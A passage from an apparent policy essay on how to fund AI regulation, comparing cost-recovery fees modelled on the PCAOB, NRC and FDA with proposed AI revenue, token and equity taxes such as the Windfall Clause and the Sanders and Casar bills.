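Private verifiers are the better parallel with the OTS. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would choose among licensed organisations, each of which would need their business. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) goes further and proposes a system centred on competition between private bodies. Developers could opt in to oversight by one of several government-authorised bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball rejects a central regulator as impractical and too slow to adapt, and argues that competing bodies could try out different methods. The government also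 authorised and oversaw the OTS, so the safeguards he includes against a race to the bottom would have to be strong.

### An audit regulator that the auditors do not fund

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, avoids most of this problem by charging the audit firms it inspects comparatively little. Congress created it in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Listed companies and brokers pay most of its budget, and each listed company's share depends on its market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the budget and the total charge each year.

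An audit firm therefore cannot threaten to take its money elsewhere, and has no formal role in setting the board's budget. This independence from the firms has not protected the board from politicians or from the SEC, which oversees it. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold the board into the SEC, but the plan failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. The board's chair left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC later approved a 2026 budget for the board about 9% smaller than the year before.

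Copying this arrangement for AI would mean charging the people who rely on safety checks, such as large business customers. That would weaken the argument that whoever creates a risk should pay for monitoring it. The pooled evaluator fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would achieve much of the same separation while developers continued to pay.

### Nuclear fees and new entrants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how cost recovery can burden newcomers. By law, it must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some excluded activities. Companies pay an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating reactor, and applicants pay for the time staff spend on their designs. The standard rate in the fee rule for fiscal year 2025 was $318 an hour.

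Hourly billing is hardest on a company with a new kind of reactor. Its application takes longer because the regulator's staff have to learn the technology, and the company must pay long before it sells any electricity. An established operator can cover its fees by selling power. Later applicants with similar designs benefit from what the staff learned without paying for it.

Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which removes most overhead costs from the hourly rate for advanced-reactor applicants. The same fee rule set their rate at $148 an hour from October 2025. The discount would cut the bill for a review taking 100,000 staff hours from $31.8 million to $14.8 million. The act also authorises prizes that would reimburse the fees of the first successful applicants with certain new designs, if Congress provides the money. Even the full bill is small compared with the cost of building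 a reactor, so delay probably deters more newcomers than fees.

The FDA has relied on exemptions for much longer. In fiscal year 2025, its waivers and exceptions covered the equivalent of 51 full drug applications, while companies paid fees on 68. Most of these exemptions were for rare diseases, and ten were waivers for small businesses. A regulator can evidently raise most of its money from industry while charging many applicants nothing.

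AI regulators should avoid billing by the hour for reviews of unfamiliar systems, because a start-up with a new way of building models would cost more to examine than a company releasing the next version of a familiar model. New York's charge avoids this problem because it covers general running costs rather than individual reviews.

### Do AI rules entrench the leaders?

Critics of AI regulation make a broader version of the same charge. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of pursuing regulatory capture. Sacks argues that the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that it can meet easily but start-ups and open-source developers cannot. He also says that an AI agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, would hold models up in long queues and help China.

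Amodei replied in an August 2026 post that the effect "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, largely sides with Amodei. He accepts that restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to meet than small restaurants do, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

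The exemptions protect small start-ups better than they protect serious challengers. A company that hopes to catch up with Anthropic must eventually cross the thresholds, possibly while still losing money. It would then face the full cost of safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, to which a levy would add little. The charge of entrenchment is therefore mostly an objection to the rules themselves rather than the levy. Sacks's worry about queues is also an argument for a levy, since drug companies accepted fees largely to pay for faster reviews.

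Thresholds can also go out of date. Ball warns that a fixed definition of a frontier model will cover more models as the technology advances, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. This is a sound objection to a threshold based on computing alone, but New York also has a revenue test, which protects small firms however cheap computing becomes.

Before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill left too many decisions to state officials. It cited a warning from Anthropic's Jack Clark that some definitions were "overly broad/unclear". The concern about discretion also applies to the assessment, because the office that spends the money will decide how much each firm pays.

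### Yearly budgets bring their own pressure

Supporters of levies reply that public funding does not guarantee independence, because legislators can starve a regulator or use its budget to punish it. Before 2008, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid the costs of the agency that supervised them, but the agency could spend the money only after Congress approved its budget each year. The agency's investigators later found that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had tried to have Congress withhold part of that budget until the agency replaced its director. This case is closer to frontier AI than banking is, because only two companies paid the fees.

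A reserve helps in a budget dispute. The law adjusts the FDA's drug fees to keep the agency's reserve between 10 and 14 weeks of operating costs, and the reserve covered about 11.5 weeks at the end of fiscal year 2025. But Congress must also specify the fees in its annual spending laws. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the FDA could keep reviewing drugs with money it already held but could not accept new applications that required a fee. The separate account in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would give CAISI more protection than the FDA has.

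### Safeguards for an AI levy

Experience with the drug fees supports setting each firm's share by a published formula. Once the formula is in law, a company cannot negotiate a lower fee in return for cooperation, and an official cannot raise the fee of a company that complains. But this protection lasts only until the law expires. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page, which logs the renewal talks, lists repeated meetings with industry about the reserve, fee "loopholes" and other financial terms. A permanent levy would give payers fewer occasions to bargain. The Obernolte–Trahan draft grants its fee power for three years, so developers could reopen the terms even more often than drug companies do.

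Developers should also not negotiate the regulator's targets in private. They know things the regulator needs to know, such as how long an evaluation takes and when a delay becomes expensive, but they can share this in public consultations alongside everyone else. The legislature could then set targets for finding dangerous faults as well as for working quickly.

The OTS's record is a reason not to let developers choose their overseer. To prevent this, a single public regulator would need authority over every large developer in its territory, and the remaining firms would have to cover the assessments if one left. With private verifiers, someone other than the developer would have to assign the work, as in the pooled fund. ARI proposes capping the share of a verifier's income that may come from one developer, but a cap would help less in such a small market. With five developers of equal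 size, even a verifier that worked for all of them would get a fifth of its income from each, more than the OTS got from Washington Mutual.

Finally, an exemption for small firms should taper off instead of ending abruptly. New York could calculate shares only on revenue above $500 million. A developer with revenue of $501 million would then pay on only $1 million, and its bill would grow gradually as its revenue approached that of the largest developers.

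## Taxes on AI revenue and windfall profits

Most of the best-known proposals to charge AI companies would send the money to households or to workers who lose their jobs, rather than fund oversight. They would raise far more than a regulator could spend.

| Proposal | What it would charge | Rate | Who would get the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | Very large profits of firms that sign | 1% to 50% | Charitable causes |
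| American Equity Fund (2021) | Market value of large companies; private land | 2.5% a year | Every adult citizen |
| Amodei's token tax (2025) | Revenue from AI models | 3% | Government, to redistribute |
| Sanders bill (2026) | Stock of companies with large AI sales | 50%, once | A public fund that pays dividends |
| Casar bill (2026) | AI tokens or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | A public jobs programme |

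### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers voluntarily sign a contract committing them in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. The amount owed depends on a firm's pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Each rate applies only to the slice of profit within its bracket, as with income tax. The paper's example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

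| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Owed on $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Not reached |

The firm would owe about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. If world output is about $120 trillion today, a firm would owe nothing until its annual profit passed $120 billion, and the 20% rate would start at $1.2 trillion. A loss-making developer would owe nothing, as under the EU's platform fee. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree.

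O'Keefe and colleagues think firms might sign because the promise costs little while windfall profits remain unlikely, and it immediately earns goodwill with staff, customers and governments. Firms might also prefer a promise they helped write over the taxes or expropriation that could follow mass unemployment. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) supports this with a mathematical model of firms racing to build transformative AI. Firms in the model gain from joining in many scenarios, join more often when the race is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are.

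The firms most likely to owe money have the least reason to sign the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it becomes more expensive as windfall profits become more likely, which is why they call the project time-sensitive. Investors might also prefer competitors that have not signed. They tentatively suggest letting signatories pay in shares, so that they can still offer new investors a prior claim on profits.

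It is harder to tell whether firms would honour the promise. The report offers good ways to counter the usual accounting tricks. The clause could count every subsidiary's profits and treat the proceeds from selling a valuable AI system as profit. But a firm with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and it could outspend its opponents in court or put pressure on lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the firm pay the charities' legal fees and give them an ownership stake, but admit that no contract is safe from challenge.

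OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. The report cites as a similar arrangement the company's "capped-profit" structure, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and its non-profit parent took a stake of about 26% instead. The company negotiated the change with two state attorneys general and broke no law or contract, but it removed the cap before the cap had cost its investors any money.

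### Public shares in AI companies

Altman (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI to shift income from workers to owners and proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The charge would apply to large companies in any industry, including supermarket chains. The fund would distribute the money and shares to all citizens over 18. Altman estimated that each would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade, assuming company and land values doubled and the tax then reduced them by 15%.

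Altman prefers a tax on value because companies can disguise profits or move them abroad. If a share returns 7% a year, an annual 2.5% tax on its value takes more than a third of the return. After ten years, the original owners would hold about 78% of the company. Altman concedes that the tax would give companies reasons to stay private and to pay out cash to shareholders instead of investing it. To soften the transition, he would apply the full rate only after the American economy had grown by 50%.

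OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with a 13-page policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). To raise revenue, the paper suggests higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's introduction to the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Some critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

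Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more drastic version in June 2026. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the stock of each AI company with annual AI sales of $200 million or more, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. Sanders estimates that it would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, partly as direct payments to Americans. That is $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 per person if all of it went to the public.

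The bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though some reports describe it as a tax on those three companies. A fund of $7 trillion implies companies worth $14 trillion, far more than those three are worth. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI, and the bill's text, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, imposes no tax on such a company until it has done so. Slow separations would therefore delay much of the money.

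Valuation and control are the main practical problems. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) notes that shares in a company like OpenAI have no agreed market price before it lists on a stock exchange. It also reports criticism that early plans for public ownership did not settle whether the fund would vote its shares. If the fund held half the stock, a government that voted those shares could control the companies it regulated. Even if it did not vote, it would gain financially from their growth.

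### Taxes on revenue and tokens

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a simpler charge in 2025, under which 3% of the revenue from language models would go to the government to redistribute. He called it a "token tax", after the small units of text that models process, although it would be charged on revenue. The Decoder reports that he admitted the tax was against his economic interest and thought it could eventually raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion a year at 3% would require about $33 trillion in annual AI revenue, roughly the size of the American economy.

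By June 2026 Amodei was less specific. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could finance a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. The essay also calls for compulsory testing of frontier models and a government power to block dangerous ones, but its regulatory proposals include no charge to pay for either.

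Anthropic (2026) was more cautious still in the policy framework it released with the essay. It lists levies on tokens, computing power or revenue as options if unemployment exceeds historical peaks, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario. It also promises to pay its "fair share". Press coverage made this sound firmer than it was. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*, discussed the announcement alongside President Trump's remark, made the same day, that AI companies should discuss "giving back something to the public".

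Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, turned the token tax into a bill that August. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raises more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and would increase as unemployment rises above that. The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, and child and elder care.

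The two bases are meant to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. A company that sells tokens worth $10 billion and books $10 billion in revenue would owe $200 million on the token base and $300 million on the revenue base, and it pays the larger amount. The token base determines the tax only when the tokens' value is more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if a company bundled its model with another product at a low price.

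Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because the developer may never make a sale. The bill would tax companies that deploy these models to cut workforce costs, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Tax inspectors would have to decide why a company had adopted a model. In the same announcement, computer scientist Serena Booth says she expects the tax to raise little if AI does not replace millions of workers. Her expectation is doubtful, since AI revenue can grow quickly without mass unemployment and the starting rate is already 3%.

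Other Democrats have similar plans. Senator Brian Schatz wants to tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on data centres' energy use. Taxes have a procedural advantage over regulation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that Congress can pass major tax laws by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while opponents can often block other bills in the Senate with a filibuster. Still, the Casar and Sanders bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

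### Why economists disagree about special taxes

The main economic argument against a token tax is that it falls on an input, something businesses use to produce other things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government with a full range of other taxes should generally avoid taxing inputs, because doing so makes companies choose worse methods of production. Suppose a company can process a batch of insurance claims for $95 with AI or $97 with older software. A 3% tax raises the cost of AI to $97.85, so the company uses the older software. This wastes $2 per batch, and the government collects nothing. If the government instead taxed the company's profits or final sales, AI would still be the cheaper method.

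In a *New York Times* interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar answered that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. The tax could therefore raise money when unemployment rose, but it would still be wasteful.

A special tax also needs a definition of AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity used to produce search results should count if the results later help train a model. As more ordinary software includes AI, companies and tax inspectors will have more such cases to dispute.

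Bornstein and Bedi (2026) warn in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that a tax on data centres' electricity would encourage companies to relocate them. Companies could not escape a tax on sales to American customers by moving their computers, but they could pass the cost on in higher prices, so some of the burden would fall on the hospitals and small businesses that use AI.

In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), the International Monetary Fund advised against special taxes on AI, arguing that they would be hard to design and could slow productivity growth. It recommended stronger general taxes on capital income instead. The same year, two IMF economists, Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin, proposed a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres to reduce their emissions. This proposal is compatible with the IMF's advice because it targets a measurable harm rather than AI itself.

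The first argument for special taxes is that prices leave out some of the harms AI causes. Faivre and Cen give the example of Ohio, where a utility told households to expect higher bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A charge on electricity use or reserved capacity would make the companies responsible take that cost into account. A revenue tax would do this poorly, because a developer with efficient data centres would pay the same as a wasteful one with equal sales. It would also do little to discourage dangerous models, since a translation service and a tool for finding software vulnerabilities would pay the same rate.

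The second argument is that existing taxes favour machines. OnLabor explains the case made by Bill Gates and others that employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI, and can deduct AI spending as a business expense. The deduction is a weak part of this argument because employers can deduct wages too. The payroll tax is a real difference. Its rate for most American employers is 7.65%, more than twice Casar's starting rate.

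In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated effective tax rates of more than 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. In their model, moving to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. They would prefer to cut taxes on labour and raise them on capital. They propose a tax on automation only if Congress will not correct the general rates, and it would apply to replacing workers rather than to every use of AI.

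The third argument concerns government revenue. If $100 billion a year moved from wages taxed at 25% to software taxed at 5%, the treasury would lose $20 billion a year. A 3% levy on the same $100 billion would recover only $3 billion. Replacing the revenue lost to a large fall in labour income would therefore require much broader taxes than a small token tax.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood write that governments could rely mainly on taxing consumption if AI displaces workers. A tax on tokens sold to final consumers would fit that approach, because it would not fall on business inputs. If autonomous AI systems later used most of the economy's resources, taxing human consumption would no longer raise enough, and governments would have to tax the systems directly. The case for special taxes is therefore much stronger in an economy with little human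 work than it was in June 2026, when Huamani reported unemployment of 4.3%.

### Should the money be earmarked?

A legislature could earmark part of a broad AI tax for safety research or a regulator. The classic defence of earmarking is James Buchanan's *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963). Buchanan compared a general budget to a shop that sells goods only in bundles. Voters must accept or reject the whole package, so they cannot show that they want more of one service and less of another. A separate tax for each service lets them compare that service's price with its benefits.

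The argument works best when the people who pay also benefit, as drivers do when fuel taxes pay for roads. It fits AI less well, because a few companies would pay while the whole public benefited from safer models. Voters might demand more oversight than it was worth if they thought it cost them nothing, and the companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for less.

Faivre and Cen give three main reasons to tax AI, which are to correct harms, redistribute gains and fund regulators. They include the last because governments struggle to pay for the expertise that monitoring and auditing require. Earmarking a share of the revenue would help protect that work from other demands on the budget, which gives supporters of AI oversight a more practical reason to favour earmarking.

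The usual objection is that the revenue depends on the tax base, not on how much money the regulator needs. If AI sales tripled, a regulator funded by a fixed share of them would have three times as much money, even if its work had grown by only half. If sales collapsed, it might have to dismiss inspectors just as struggling developers began to cut corners. Legislators can also offset the new money by cutting other funding. A regulator that receives $100 million from the general budget gains nothing from an earmarked $60 million if Congress then cuts its appropriation to $40 million.

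Cost recovery avoids the first problem because the regulator's spending determines how much firms pay. For research, which has no natural budget, a legislature could earmark a sum that rises with inflation and review it every few years. This would give researchers a predictable income that doesn't depend on the financial results of the companies they study.

### The innovation objection and the size of the charge

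Opponents of AI taxes argue that the taxes would take money from research and new products. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the tax. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing that November. A 3% levy would have raised $510 million in that quarter, enough to fund the federal AI standards centre for five years at the proposed $100 million a year.

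Even Anthropic would notice such a levy. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and absorbing the whole charge would have nearly doubled it. It could have raised prices instead, which would have reduced sales. Either way, the levy would have added about 3% to its operating costs, a much smaller burden than losing half its stock under the Sanders bill.

A fee that only covers the cost of regulation can be much smaller than a levy on revenue. The five hypothetical developers in the New York example have combined revenue of $500 billion. Fees totaling $100 million a year would take 0.02% of that, while a 3% levy would take $15 billion, or 150 times as much.

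The economic damage differs by even more. Doubling a small tax prevents about twice as many transactions, and the average lost transaction would have been worth twice as much to the buyer and seller, so the damage grows roughly with the square of the rate. By this rule of thumb, a 3% levy would do about 22,500 times as much damage as a 0.02% fee on the same sales.

For this reason, evidence that a large tax reduced investment would be of little use in predicting the effects of a small cost-recovery fee. Similarly, drug companies have kept developing medicines while paying user fees, but that does not show that AI companies would invest as much under a heavy tax on their revenue or stock. The risk of capture also differs, because a tax paid into the general treasury gives developers no special influence over their regulator.

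A levy that is small relative to the industry's total revenue can still be a heavy burden on one company. If the five developers split the $100 million equally, the smallest would pay 2% of its revenue, close to the rate of Amodei's token tax.
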